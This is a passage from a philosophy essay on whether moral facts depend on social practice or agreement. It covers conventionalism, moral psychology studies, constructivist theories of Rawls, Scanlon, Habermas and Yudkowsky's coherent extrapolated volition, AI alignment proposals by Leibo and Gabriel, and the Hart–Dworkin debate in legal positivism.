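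Which moral codes Copp's theory rules out depends on what societies need. Critics object that a society in unusual circumstances might rationally choose a repulsive code. Suppose a besieged city could feed itself only by forced labour, and a code permitting this would hold the city together better than any other. Copp could reply that the labourers belong to the society too, so a code that ruins their lives serves it badly. But then the theory needs a fair way to weigh some members' needs against others', and fairness between people is one of the things a moral theory should explain.

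David Wong also limits relativism in *Natural Moralities* (2006). He thinks more than one morality can be true, but not every one. Moralities exist to help people cooperate and live worthwhile lives, and human nature restricts which ones can do this. For example, Wong expects every adequate morality to include some norm of reciprocity. He also requires that a society be able to justify its rules to the people who live under them without relying on falsehoods, which would rule out a slave society that depended on a myth about its slaves. Within these limits, one society may put individual rights first and another relationships and community, without either being mistaken.

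The more such limits a theory includes, the less it depends on any society's actual practices. Wong's limits come from facts about human beings and from the functions of morality, and these would be the same even if a whole society denied them. His theory is conventionalist about the choices these limits leave open, which is where conventionalism is most plausible.

### "How can we live together?"

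A recent version of the view comes from AI researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue that standards of appropriate behaviour are socially constructed and often arbitrary. They define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, and a sanction as anything that conveys approval or disapproval. They count behaviour as a norm when a conventional pattern of sanctions shared among strangers encourages it. Their definition starts from how people react to behaviour rather than from what people expect of one another, as Bicchieri's does.

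Much work on AI safety aims at "alignment", which means making AI systems act as people intend or in line with human values. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, think that much of this work relies on an unstated "Axiom of Rational Convergence". The axiom is that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on a single ethics. Their main example is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have AI pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. They choose to do without the axiom, which they compare to Euclid's parallel postulate, because geometers can replace that postulate without contradiction.

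That is why they want to replace the question "How do we align AI with human values?" with "How can we live together?" The old question presupposes a single coherent set of values that somebody could discover and build into a machine. They doubt such a set exists, and they worry that trying to install one would impose one group's values on everybody else. They also think societies have never needed a single set of values. Legislators can disagree about almost everything and still pass laws, and people obey a judge whose ruling they dislike because they accept the procedure.

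Leibo and colleagues draw their practical proposals from this. They want AI systems to have more information about their setting, because a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be quite wrong for a technical support assistant. They also want communities to shape the norms of the systems they use, and would divide authority over those norms among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

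This is reasonable advice for people who build AI, since nobody can wait for humanity to settle its moral disagreements. It is weaker as a view about moral facts. Leibo and colleagues point out that many disagreements have persisted despite more education and more time to think. This is good evidence that people will not converge soon, but the axiom concerns ideal conditions, which nobody has observed. Even if people would never converge, a realist could say that some of them would still be wrong.

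They also reply to the charge of relativism by saying that the content of norms varies, but the mechanisms that let people coexist can be studied rigorously, just as good stitching holds a quilt together whatever its pattern. They call this pragmatism. But the same mechanisms can keep bad practices in place, as Leibo and colleagues admit in the earlier paper, and calling those practices bad requires a standard. One of their examples of how societies stay stable is that American officials enforced school desegregation after the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling in *Brown v. Board of Education*, although many people hated it. Segregation had been stable for decades too. If stability were the only test, it would be hard to explain why the country should have risked so much conflict to end it.

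### Which society counts

In the town with the Sunday norm, one shopkeeper closes on Saturday instead for religious reasons. Her congregation sees nothing wrong with Sunday trade, but her neighbours think it is wrong. If right and wrong depend on her society, a defender of the view has to say whether that society is the congregation or the town.

In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) accepts that a person can hold several moralities that make conflicting demands. His example is Antigone, who in Sophocles' play must choose between burying her brother and obeying the king. "She ought to bury him" and "she ought not to" can both be true, each relative to a morality she accepts. This is consistent and describes her predicament well, but it does not help her decide. Nor does it help the shopkeeper, who already knows what her congregation and her neighbours think and wants to know which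 to follow.

Copp's theory raises the same problem at a larger scale. A town, a country and perhaps humanity as a whole all need some cooperation, and it might be rational for each to choose a different code. Leibo and colleagues would leave such conflicts to courts, legislatures and negotiation. They discuss a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, a case in which one community's norm affects people outside it. A court can decide the case, but the judges need reasons for their ruling, and the two communities' norms support opposite rulings.

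The problem also affects arguments between societies. Suppose an American says that causing animals needless pain is wrong, and someone from a society with no such rule says that it is not. If each means "according to our morality", both are right and they are not disagreeing. Harman replies that people who argue like this do mean to disagree, because they normally assume that they share the relevant standards. If they discover that their standards differ, he thinks they should stop saying simply that the act is or is not wrong. This explains why the argument feels like a real one, but it has the odd result that the deepest moral disputes would be misunderstandings, which both sides should drop once they see that their standards differ.

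### Why a practice binds those who reject it

Harman argues that the rule against killing strangers does not bind the employee of Murder, Incorporated, who does not accept it. On Harman's view, a moral demand applies to a person only if she accepts it, or would accept it but for ignorance, bad reasoning or some mental defect. A law, by contrast, applies to everyone in its territory whether or not they have any reason to obey. People who share a moral agreement may still resist and punish those outside it, though the agreement itself may limit how they do so.

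Most people will find it hard to accept that a man can escape a duty not to kill by having no use for it. A conventionalist can avoid this by saying, with Copp, that a justified code applies to all members of the society, whatever they think of it. But then she has to explain why the killer should care. Hume saw this problem in his later *Enquiry* on morals, where he imagines a "sensible knave" who thinks that honesty is a good general rule but cheats whenever he can do so safely. Hume admits that if the knave's heart does not rebel at this, it will be hard to find an argument that convinces him.

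Realists cannot convince the knave either, because someone unmoved by his society's rules may also be unmoved by stance-independent moral facts. The lack of a motive is therefore not a special problem for conventionalists. Realists do have the advantage that they can say the killer does wrong regardless of what he or anyone else accepts, which is what most people want to say.

### Moore's open question

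According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, modern metaethics began with G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). His argument, described in the last section, relies on the fact that people can always ask whether what their society's rules require is really good.

The comparison with water and H2O shows that moral facts could still turn out to be facts about social practice. But chemists had reasons to identify water with H2O, since the molecular structure explained how water boils, freezes and reacts. A conventionalist's theory needs similar explanatory success, and it would have to explain the judgments people make when they criticise their own society's rules.

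Harman can explain some of those judgments. A person who questions a rule may be asking whether it fits the rest of the agreement, or whether the agreement defeats its own purposes. But on his account of harm and help, the duty to help is weak because the rich had more to bargain with, and a poor man may well ask whether it *should* be so weak. Harman replies that terms forced on people in a weak position may be wrong by the agreement's own standards. That may be so, but the poor man's question would make sense even if they were not.

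Copp's theory leaves less room for the question, because the test of a society's rules is whether the society would be rational to choose them. Someone could still wonder whether what is rational for a society is fair to each of its members. Moore's argument does not refute any of these theories, but it helps to show that each becomes more plausible as it relies less on the rules actually in force.

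### What children and adults treat as conventional

Psychologists have studied whether people treat moral rules as conventions. Elliot Turiel began this research in the 1970s. As Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, he and his colleagues told children short stories in which a child did something such as hitting another child or calling a teacher by her first name. The researchers asked whether the act was wrong, and why. They also asked whether it would still be wrong if there were no rule against it or the head of the school allowed it, and whether it would be wrong in another school or country.

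By age four, most children gave different answers for the two kinds of act. They said that hitting was wrong even with permission, and wrong in other places too, because it hurt someone, but that using the teacher's first name was wrong only where a rule forbade it. These results were strong evidence against earlier psychologists' view that young children see all rules alike, as things that adults impose. Researchers found the same pattern in several countries and religious groups, and in autistic children.

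It is less clear that the pattern marks a general boundary between moral and conventional rules. In a 1987 study, Richard Shweder and colleagues asked Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar about a son who had a haircut and ate chicken the day after his father's death. The Hindus treated this as a serious moral offence, while Americans near the University of Chicago saw nothing wrong with it. Turiel answered that the Hindus believed the son's actions would keep his father's soul from salvation, so they too were objecting to a harm.

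Jonathan Haidt and colleagues (1993) therefore asked people directly whether anyone was hurt. One of their stories was about a family that ate its dog after a car had killed it. They compared Philadelphia with two Brazilian cities and found that in all three, people of lower social status were more likely to treat such acts as moral offences. The difference between social groups was larger than the difference between cities. However, the researchers did not ask whether an authority could permit the acts, so they did not fully test Turiel's claim. Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues included that question in studies published in 2016 and 2020, and found that people treated many acts as moral offences despite judging them harmless.

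Asking participants whether they see harm can also help defend Turiel's claim. Shaun Nichols (2002) found that people thought it wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his glass before drinking from it, even if the host allowed it, and argued that they judged it this way because it disgusted them. When Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment, 71% of their participants thought that the other guests suffered because of the spitting. These participants were more likely than the rest to say that the host's permission made no difference.

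Daniel Kelly and colleagues (2007) also challenged the theory, using harms more serious than those in a playground. In one of their stories about adults, an officer whips a sailor for being drunk on duty. If Turiel's pattern held for harmful acts in general, people's judgment of the whipping should not depend on whether it took place today or three hundred years ago, when it was a common punishment, or on whether someone in authority had approved it. For some people, these details did matter. Daniel Fessler and colleagues (2015) likewise found that people judged harmful acts less bad if they had happened long ago or far away.

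Critics have disputed the methods of both studies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether Turiel's test identifies moral judgments. Leibo and colleagues cite the encyclopedia's review when they say that others have "effectively rebutted" Turiel, but their claim is stronger than the review's conclusion. Stich goes further in a lecture, *The definition of morality* (Canal-U), where he argues that we can learn nothing of interest from the test about how to define morality. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, doubts that moral judgment is a distinct kind of judgment.

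The test has a poor record in at least one application, the study of psychopaths. In 1995 James Blair compared ten psychopathic offenders with ten other offenders and reported that the psychopaths did not distinguish moral from conventional rules. Several philosophers concluded that psychopaths cannot make real moral judgments. But Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) tested 109 offenders with a modified version and found that their overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did.

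Other psychologists have asked adults more directly whether they think moral claims are objective. Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley (2008) gave people statements about science, morality, convention and taste, told them that someone else disagreed, and asked whether the other person must be mistaken or both could be right. People treated moral statements as more objective than statements about convention or taste, and nearly as objective as scientific ones. But their answers varied with the issue, and they were much more likely to say that someone must be mistaken about robbery than about abortion.

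Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Wright (2020) thought questions like these were too crude. Someone who says that both sides could be right might only be imagining that the two sides face different circumstances. When Pölzler and Wright explained the options more carefully and offered more of them, most answers favoured a view on which morality is not objective, often one on which it depends on individuals or cultures. Together the two studies suggest that many people have no settled theory of what moral facts are, and that their answers depend a good deal on how researchers ask the question.

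Even perfect experiments of this kind would show only how people think about morality, not whether they are right. Machery and Stich warn that psychologists sometimes confuse whether a judgment is a *moral* judgment with whether it is true. A person who thinks eating chicken after a funeral is wrong everywhere is making a moral judgment, but may be mistaken.

Turiel's results are also less of a problem for conventionalists than they seem. A head teacher's permission is not a society's practice, so a conventionalist can agree that hitting remains wrong when a head teacher allows it. Copp could add that every society has reason to choose a rule against unprovoked hitting, which would make it wrong in other countries too. In a paper also called *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Nicholas Southwood proposes that moral and conventional judgments differ in the role that social practices play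 in grounding them. This fits the children's explanations, which mention a victim's pain for moral judgments and a rule for conventional ones. But a conventionalist could reply that pain is relevant because of a rule, and that this rule exists because of a practice.

Evidence that people are objectivists would count against a conventionalist who claims to describe what ordinary speakers mean. It would not count against Harman's view, because he allows that many people use moral words as if the same principles applied to everyone. He thinks people should change how they use these words, as physicists changed their use of "mass" and "simultaneous" after Einstein. Evidence that most people are not objectivists would weaken Enoch's claim that ordinary moral thought aspires to objectivity, but it would not show that slavery could become right if enough people approved of it.

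## The view that moral facts depend on what people would agree to

Constructivists agree with realists that slavery would not become right if enough people approved of it, but they explain this differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), they think moral facts depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. Slaveholding societies never met any plausible version of those conditions, if only because they did not seek the agreement of the people they enslaved, so their approval does not make slavery right. But constructivists deny that there are moral facts independent of everything anyone would accept, so the facts they believe in are not stance-independent in Cuneo's sense.

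Sociologists sometimes use "constructivism" for the claim that societies make their ethics out of norms and attitudes. In *Constructivism in ethics*, O'Neill (1998) distinguishes this claim from philosophers' constructivism, which concerns how people can justify moral principles, not where the principles came from.

Realists think moral reasoning is like a criminal trial, which tries to find out something that is already true. A jury can follow every rule and still convict an innocent man. Constructivists think moral reasoning is more like a fair lottery, where nobody is the rightful winner before the draw, except that reasons rather than chance determine the result. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard calls her version "procedural realism," the view that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them.

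### Choosing without knowing who you are

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls proposed the most famous procedure. He asks which principles people would choose for their society's main institutions from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, talents, religion or moral beliefs, so nobody can design principles to suit herself. In Harman's account of morality as a bargain, the duty to help others is weak because the rich know that they are rich, which they would not know behind the veil.

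Rawls argues that people in this position would insist on equal basic liberties, since anyone might turn out to belong to a persecuted minority. They would allow economic inequalities only if everyone had a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities benefited the worst-off.

Researchers have since tried a version of Rawls's veil of ignorance on real people. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, participants chose principles to govern an AI system. The researchers explain in Nautilus that people who did not know their own social position were more likely to choose principles that favoured the worst-off. This fits Rawls's prediction, but his veil also hides people's moral beliefs, which experimenters cannot do.

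Rawls offered the veil of ignorance as a standard people could share when making political decisions, not as an account of all moral facts. He thought that when people appeal to independent moral truths in political disputes, they reach a stalemate in which each side accuses the other of blindness, yet they still have to decide what to do together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he deliberately takes no position in his political constructivism on which moral view is correct.

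### Principles no one could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) covers more of morality. On his account, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. Scanlon imagines people who know who they are and want to find principles that others with the same aim could also accept. They compare the strongest objection any one person has to a principle with the strongest objection any one person has to the alternatives.

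In Scanlon's best-known example, equipment has fallen on Jones in a television station's transmitter room. He is getting painful electric shocks, and rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Jones has a much stronger objection to waiting than any single viewer has to missing part of the match. Scanlon does not let the viewers add their small objections together, so the station must rescue him however many people are watching.

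The same test applies to the town with the Sunday norm. The shopkeeper who closes on Saturday objects to losing a second day's trade, and some workers would object to losing their shared day off. If the town could meet both objections by letting each owner choose a closing day and letting workers refuse Sunday shifts, the shopkeeper could reasonably reject the present norm, regardless of the ballot result.

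### Agreement in real discussion

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought no one could settle such questions by reasoning on their own. In essays published in the 1980s, he argued that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could approve of it as a participant in a discussion. In this discussion, anyone may take part, question any claim and express their own needs, and nobody may use force or pressure. The participants must all be able to accept how following the norm would probably affect each person's interests.

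Habermas objected that a single thinker could carry out Rawls's procedure alone. She might misunderstand what other people need, and they might not fully know it themselves until they had to explain it to somebody. He therefore insisted on real discussion. In the town, a public meeting might first reveal that most people do not mind Sunday opening. No inhabitant could have worked this out by imagining her neighbours' opinions, because most inhabitants are wrong about what their neighbours think.

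But actual agreement is not enough for Habermas either. The shopkeeper might vote for Sunday closing because she is afraid of losing customers, and a unanimous vote would then show very little. Habermas therefore requires real people to talk to each other, but he judges their conversation against ideal conditions, such as a meeting in which nobody is afraid.

### Whether a simulation could replace the agreement

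Rawls's procedure would be the easiest to simulate. He points out that people behind the veil of ignorance all reason from the same information, so any one of them, picked at random, would choose the same principles as the rest. A machine that could reason as well as that person would choose them too.

Scanlon's test doesn't require a vote either, but whoever applies it has to judge how strong people's reasons are. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, noted that this was well beyond most AI systems of the time. Language models can now argue fluently about such reasons. It is still hard to check whether a model has weighed them correctly, and people who disagree about the reasons will disagree about that too.

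For Habermas, a simulated discussion could at most predict what a real one would produce. (The Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups, still asks its human participants what they think of the drafts.)

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is not even a weak kind of contract. Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but nobody made him an offer. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday does not give anyone the right to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

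Constructivists can accept this. They use the hypothetical agreement to identify principles that everyone has good reason to accept, not to claim that people are bound by promises they never made. So a perfect simulation might show that a rule is justified, but not that anyone had consented to it.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a hypothetical procedure that only a machine could carry out. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky says Fred's *volition* is for box B.

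He suggests that an AI far more capable than any human should work out humanity's volition on a much larger scale. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together.

The wish to be a better person matters because people have desires they would rather not have. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. In fact Fred hates Steve, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes from Fred's own standards that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

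This is mainly a proposal for what to build, but Yudkowsky thinks about moral questions in the same way. He says that all he can do is take the answer he would give under these conditions and call it right. He doubts that there is a single moral theory for everyone to find. If some argument were one that every open-minded person had to accept, the extrapolation would include it, so a realist could treat the procedure as a way of discovering moral facts.

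The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. The strength and clarity of a preference count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky would require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He imagines an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. That might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably would justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

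The AI should leave the options open where the future depends on choices humanity has not yet made. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should set the problem aside and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely".

Yudkowsky revised part of this within two days and left both versions in the essay. He now saw the extrapolation as a way to choose a better procedure, which might be quite unlike the first, and worried that requiring broad agreement at the start would make the programmers' mistakes too hard to undo. He therefore no longer considered the coherence rules essential to the initial design. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* again limits the AI to what most extrapolated humans would predictably want.

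The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values do not converge as one of the proposal's main problems, and Leibo and colleagues decline to assume convergence. Yudkowsky's proposal does not require people to agree about everything. Nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, to use Arbital's example, and an AI following the proposal could act on that. But it would have much less to contribute to disputes over taxes or abortion if informed people remained divided about them.

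It would also be hard to know whether the procedure had worked. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome. But he thinks that if Americans in 1800 had seen the America of 2000, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge with today's values might likewise reject a real moral improvement. Without a judge, people would have to trust the outcome without being able to tell whether it was a disaster.

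### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, thinks that AI developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can regard as fair, rather than for the true moral theory. One reason is that every leading theory has implausible consequences in some cases or leaves too much undecided. The other, which follows Rawls, is that even if someone had found the true theory, reasonable people would still disagree about values, and evidence and argument alone would not persuade them all. Building one moral doctrine into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on everybody else.

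Gabriel explores three ways of finding principles that people could agree on. One is to look for an "overlapping consensus", in which people support the same principle for different reasons. For example, some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, and others because they see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state. Such agreement may be shallower than it looks. Gabriel cites a study of 84 documents on AI ethics by Anna Jobin and colleagues, who found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what the principles meant.

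Gabriel also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance. He thinks that people behind it would want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, to remain open to human control. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from the technology and those who lose. Under a strong version of this principle, AI would have to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned. His remaining suggestion is to combine people's views through voting and public debate, so that their endorsement would be actual and not only hypothetical.

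Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), apply the idea to two common goals for AI systems: following human intentions, and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They object that neither goal gives enough guidance when a system affects several people at once and, more importantly, that neither takes seriously the need to justify the system's actions to the people affected. A user may intend something that harms her neighbour, and the neighbour has a claim too. Gabriel and Keeling want AI systems to follow principles that come from fair processes. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes a similar proposal and adds the condition that society actively endorse the principles.

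Gabriel's argument gives constructivism about moral facts less support than it may seem to. The principle that people should not impose their values on others who reasonably reject them is itself a moral principle, and a realist can hold that it is true whatever anyone thinks. Gabriel describes the problem as political, "not metaphysical", so he doesn't need to deny this. He also wants limits on AI where a society widely supports oppressive practices, and warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because whole societies have accepted serious injustices. A constructivist can explain those errors by appealing to what people would have agreed to under better conditions, but then needs to say what makes those conditions better.

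### What goes into the ideal conditions

Critics of constructivism raise a dilemma. If the ideal conditions for agreement already contain moral assumptions, the procedure cannot explain where morality comes from. If they contain none, it is unclear why anyone should care about the result.

The first problem appears in each procedure. Rawls describes the people behind the veil as free and equal, but a nobleman who thinks his birth entitles him to rule has no reason to choose principles as if he might be a peasant. Habermas gives everyone affected an equal right to speak. Yudkowsky would extrapolate the wishes of humans now alive, and chimpanzees would matter only if those humans would want them to count. He admits that handing the decision to humanity is itself a decision.

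Suppose, then, that the conditions include only full information and skill at getting what one wants. Gabriel points out that a person could meet these conditions and still have any aim, as Hume thought, including hurting people. A sadist who knows everything about pain may just become better at causing it. If the constructivist adds that a rational person would not have such aims, she is relying on a richer idea of rationality, and there is little agreement about what that is.

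Enoch raised a related problem in his 2005 paper "Why Idealize?" People prefer to read a watch in good light because it helps them see the time, which does not depend on what they see. A realist can give the same reason for trusting informed and impartial judgments. Someone who thinks that these judgments *make* things right cannot say that being informed and impartial helps people see what was already right.

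The example of Fred and his diamond suggests one reply, which is that the reason for idealising comes from the person's own aims. Correcting Fred's mistake about the boxes gives him what he wanted all along. This reply works well for mistakes about facts and for desires that a person wishes she didn't have, but not for someone who is content with his cruelty.

Scanlon instead replies that people can reasonably reject a principle without first assuming that it permits wrong acts. Otherwise, his theory would be circular. Jones, for example, can object to the electric shocks because they hurt, before anyone has decided whether leaving him there is wrong. Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that agreement adds anything in cases like this. She could not believe that torturing babies is wrong because people would reject principles that allow it, when what happens to the babies seems reason enough. Scanlon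 can answer that pain alone does not explain why Jones's suffering outweighs the disappointment of millions of viewers, whereas the need to justify the rule to each person does. However, he also thinks that truths about reasons do not depend on agreement. This makes him a constructivist about wrongness, though his view of reasons is close to Enoch's.

Korsgaard tries to avoid all moral assumptions by starting from what it takes to be an agent. People can step back from their desires and ask whether to act on them. According to Korsgaard, when they choose a goal, they treat it as valuable because they chose it, and so they must value their own capacity to choose. Consistency then requires them to value the same capacity in others. A member of the Mafia fails as a rational agent because he cannot justify his conduct by principles that everyone could follow. Harman's contented employee of Murder,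 Incorporated would fail for the same reason, whatever his upbringing.

Critics reply that something can make value possible without being valuable itself, and some think Korsgaard secretly relies on a realist premise about the value of humanity. Korsgaard answers that some standards apply to a thing because of the kind of thing it is. A house that gives no shelter is not really a house, and someone who ignores the principles of rational agency is not fully an agent. But the employee of Murder, Incorporated makes plans and choices and carries them out. If Korsgaard says that this is not full agency, he may ask why he should want to be a full agent.

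In his later work, Rawls accepts the moral assumptions. Citizens of a democracy already think of each other as free and equal, and they can use the procedure to work out what this commits them to. They may learn something, because people who accept equality may never have noticed what it implies about inherited wealth. But Rawls has little to say to the consistent slave society of the earlier sections, whose members don't regard one another as equals. If he extends equality to that society anyway, he needs a defence of equality that the procedure cannot supply. Otherwise, his view is a refined form of conventionalism. This makes constructivism more convincing as an account of what fairness requires among people who accept each other as equals than as a complete account of moral facts.

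### When different ideal conditions give different answers

The economist John Harsanyi used a procedure much like Rawls's veil before Rawls did, and reached a different conclusion. In Harsanyi's version, each person assumes that she has an equal chance of being anyone in society. Suppose she must choose between two arrangements for a hundred people, where the numbers measure how well their lives go:

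| | Ninety people | Ten people | Average | Worst-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrangement A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Arrangement B | 20 | 5 | 18.5 | 5 |

Harsanyi's chooser prefers B because it gives her an expected result of 18.5. Rawls thinks that people behind the veil have no basis for assigning equal chances, and that they should avoid outcomes they could not live with. His parties would compare how the worst-off fare and choose A. Rawls measures people's shares of goods such as income, while Harsanyi measures well-being, but they would disagree even if they used the same measure. Both procedures are impartial, so we can't tell which is right from impartiality alone.

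Yudkowsky expects something similar in his own proposal, where different reasonable starting definitions of volition might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard. He is not much troubled by this as long as the result is a good place to live. But someone who would do well under one end point and badly under another has a reason to care which one the programmers happen to reach.

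A constructivist could reply that the purpose of the agreement determines the right conditions. Rawls wants principles that everyone can still live with after the veil lifts, and a person who lost Harsanyi's gamble might not be able to. This is a reason to prefer Rawls's version, though this reason again depends on a view about what people owe the losers.

She could also count as moral facts only what every reasonable version of the procedure supports. All the versions in this section would probably condemn slavery but leave many disputes about distribution without a single correct answer. This is a drawback, because people in such disputes usually think that one side is right. The position is still consistent, and it matches Yudkowsky's instruction to leave options open where people's wishes diverge.

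On Sunday opening, the procedures would probably rule out a norm that survives because people misjudge what their neighbours think. They could still give different answers about how much trade the town may restrict so that a few workers can spend the day with their families. Harsanyi would add up the gains and losses across all hundred inhabitants, while Scanlon would ask which of them had the strongest objection.

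## How law and political argument use social facts

Suppose the town council ends the dispute over Sunday opening by passing a by-law that lets each owner choose a closing day. People might still argue about whether that was fair, but a shopkeeper could learn what the by-law required by reading it, without first deciding whose objection was strongest. Law is useful largely because people who disagree about justice can still agree about what the law is. Such agreement is easiest to explain if legal facts are social facts.

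### What makes something law

Legal positivists think that laws are social facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism*, the laws in force in a society depend on which standards its officials recognise as authoritative, such as statutes, court decisions or customs. On this view, the justice or injustice of a policy is not enough to settle whether it is law. A positivist can therefore say that slavery in South Carolina in 1850 was both legal and wrong.

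H. L. A. Hart gave the most influential version of this view in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Some legal rules tell people what to do, like the rule against theft. Others are rules about rules. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism*, Hart thought a full legal system needs three kinds of these. The most important is the "rule of recognition", which specifies the features that make something a law in a given society.

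In one of Hart's examples, a county council's by-law is binding because a minister's order authorised it, and a statute authorised the order. The statute is law because British courts treat whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts as law. No further law authorises that rule. Hart compared asking whether the rule is legally valid with asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris is correct.

The rule of recognition exists because officials follow it and think they should. A mere habit among judges would not be enough. In *Explaining Theoretical Disagreement*, Leiter (2009) imagines asking the chief justice of the United States why he strikes down statutes that conflict with the Constitution. The chief justice would answer that this is his duty as a judge. In Epstein's terms, Parliament's vote is the ground of a particular law, and the officials' practice is an anchor for the rule of recognition.

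### When judges disagree about what counts as law

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued for decades that this picture leaves out morality. Shapiro (2007) separates two of Dworkin's objections in *The “Hart-Dworkin” Debate*. The first, from 1967, was that courts rely on moral principles as well as rules. In 1960, a New Jersey court held a carmaker liable for injuries from a defect despite a signed waiver. The court found no rule that let it ignore the waiver, so it appealed to principles, such as the special obligations of carmakers.

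Some positivists answered that moral principles can be part of the law if judges have a convention of treating them as law. Others answered that the law sometimes requires judges to apply standards from outside the law. On both accounts, a practice among judges still ultimately determines what the law is.

Dworkin's second objection, in *Law's Empire* (1986), is harder to answer. One of his examples is *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case. Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather to stop him changing a will that favoured Elmer, and the statutes on wills made no exception for murderers. The majority refused him the inheritance because the legislators would never have wanted him to have it. A dissenting judge would have applied the statutes as written.

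Another example is a 1978 Supreme Court case about the snail darter, a three-inch fish. The Tennessee Valley Authority had already spent $78 million on a dam that threatened to wipe out the fish. Chief Justice Burger held that the plain words of the Endangered Species Act required the work to stop, however wasteful that was. Justice Powell thought courts should not read a statute to produce an absurd result unless Congress clearly intended it.

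In both cases the judges agreed on which statutes the legislature had passed and how they were worded. They disagreed about how a legislature's act makes law, specifically whether the statute's words or the legislature's intentions determine what the law is. On Hart's view, the shared practice of officials settles that question. If officials have no shared practice on it, then neither side can be right, though both sides wrote as if one of them was.

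Dworkin explained disputes about the law by saying that judges look for a purpose that fits the legal record and gives it the best moral justification. Judges with different moral views will then reach different conclusions about the law. If he was right, legal facts depend partly on moral facts.

Positivists often reply that Burger and Powell were really arguing about what the law should be. They usually explain that judges hide this because the public expects them to apply the law, not make it. Dworkin asked why Burger would then choose a result he thought wasteful. Shapiro does not find this convincing, since Burger may have cared less about the dam than about stopping judges from setting aside statutes whose results they dislike. But he adds a better objection to the positivists' reply, which is that law professors have the same arguments in academic journals, and most of them have no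 reason to hide what they are really arguing about.

Leiter accepts that people in these disputes are either disguising a proposal or making a mistake, but he thinks this does positivism little harm. Most possible legal disputes never get further than a lawyer's office, and he suggests they outnumber the cases before the highest court by roughly a million to one. He thinks a theory of law should explain this widespread agreement first. His critics answer that lawyers may agree about results for different reasons, so their agreement about cases does not prove that they agree about what makes something law.

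*How to Answer Dworkin's Argument from Theoretical Disagreement* (Watson 2022) offers a reply that doesn't accuse anyone of confusion or pretence. On this account, officials agree that the meaning of a statute determines the law, but they disagree about what gives a statute its meaning. In some cases this disagreement leaves the law unsettled, and a judge then argues for one answer. Her role generally requires her to present that answer as what the law already demands, but lawyers know this, so she deceives no one. *The Grounds of Law* (Duarte d'Almeida 2016) argues that Hart never held the view Dworkin attacked, that law is a matter of plain historical fact.

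Watson's reply is the strongest of these. It does imply that New York law had not settled whether Elmer could inherit until the court decided, which the judges on both sides would have denied. But it is not absurd for a legal question to be unsettled, and despite this dispute, much of law plainly depends on what officials do. In 1979, for example, Congress changed the law by exempting the dam from the Endangered Species Act, and the Authority finished building it. Hardly anyone would say that the vote also changed whether wiping out the fish was wrong.

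### Why a vote changes the law

The American legal philosopher Mark Greenberg argues in *How Facts Make Law* that social facts, such as votes and judgments, cannot determine the content of the law on their own. In his view, there must also be a reason why a given vote or judgment contributes what it does.

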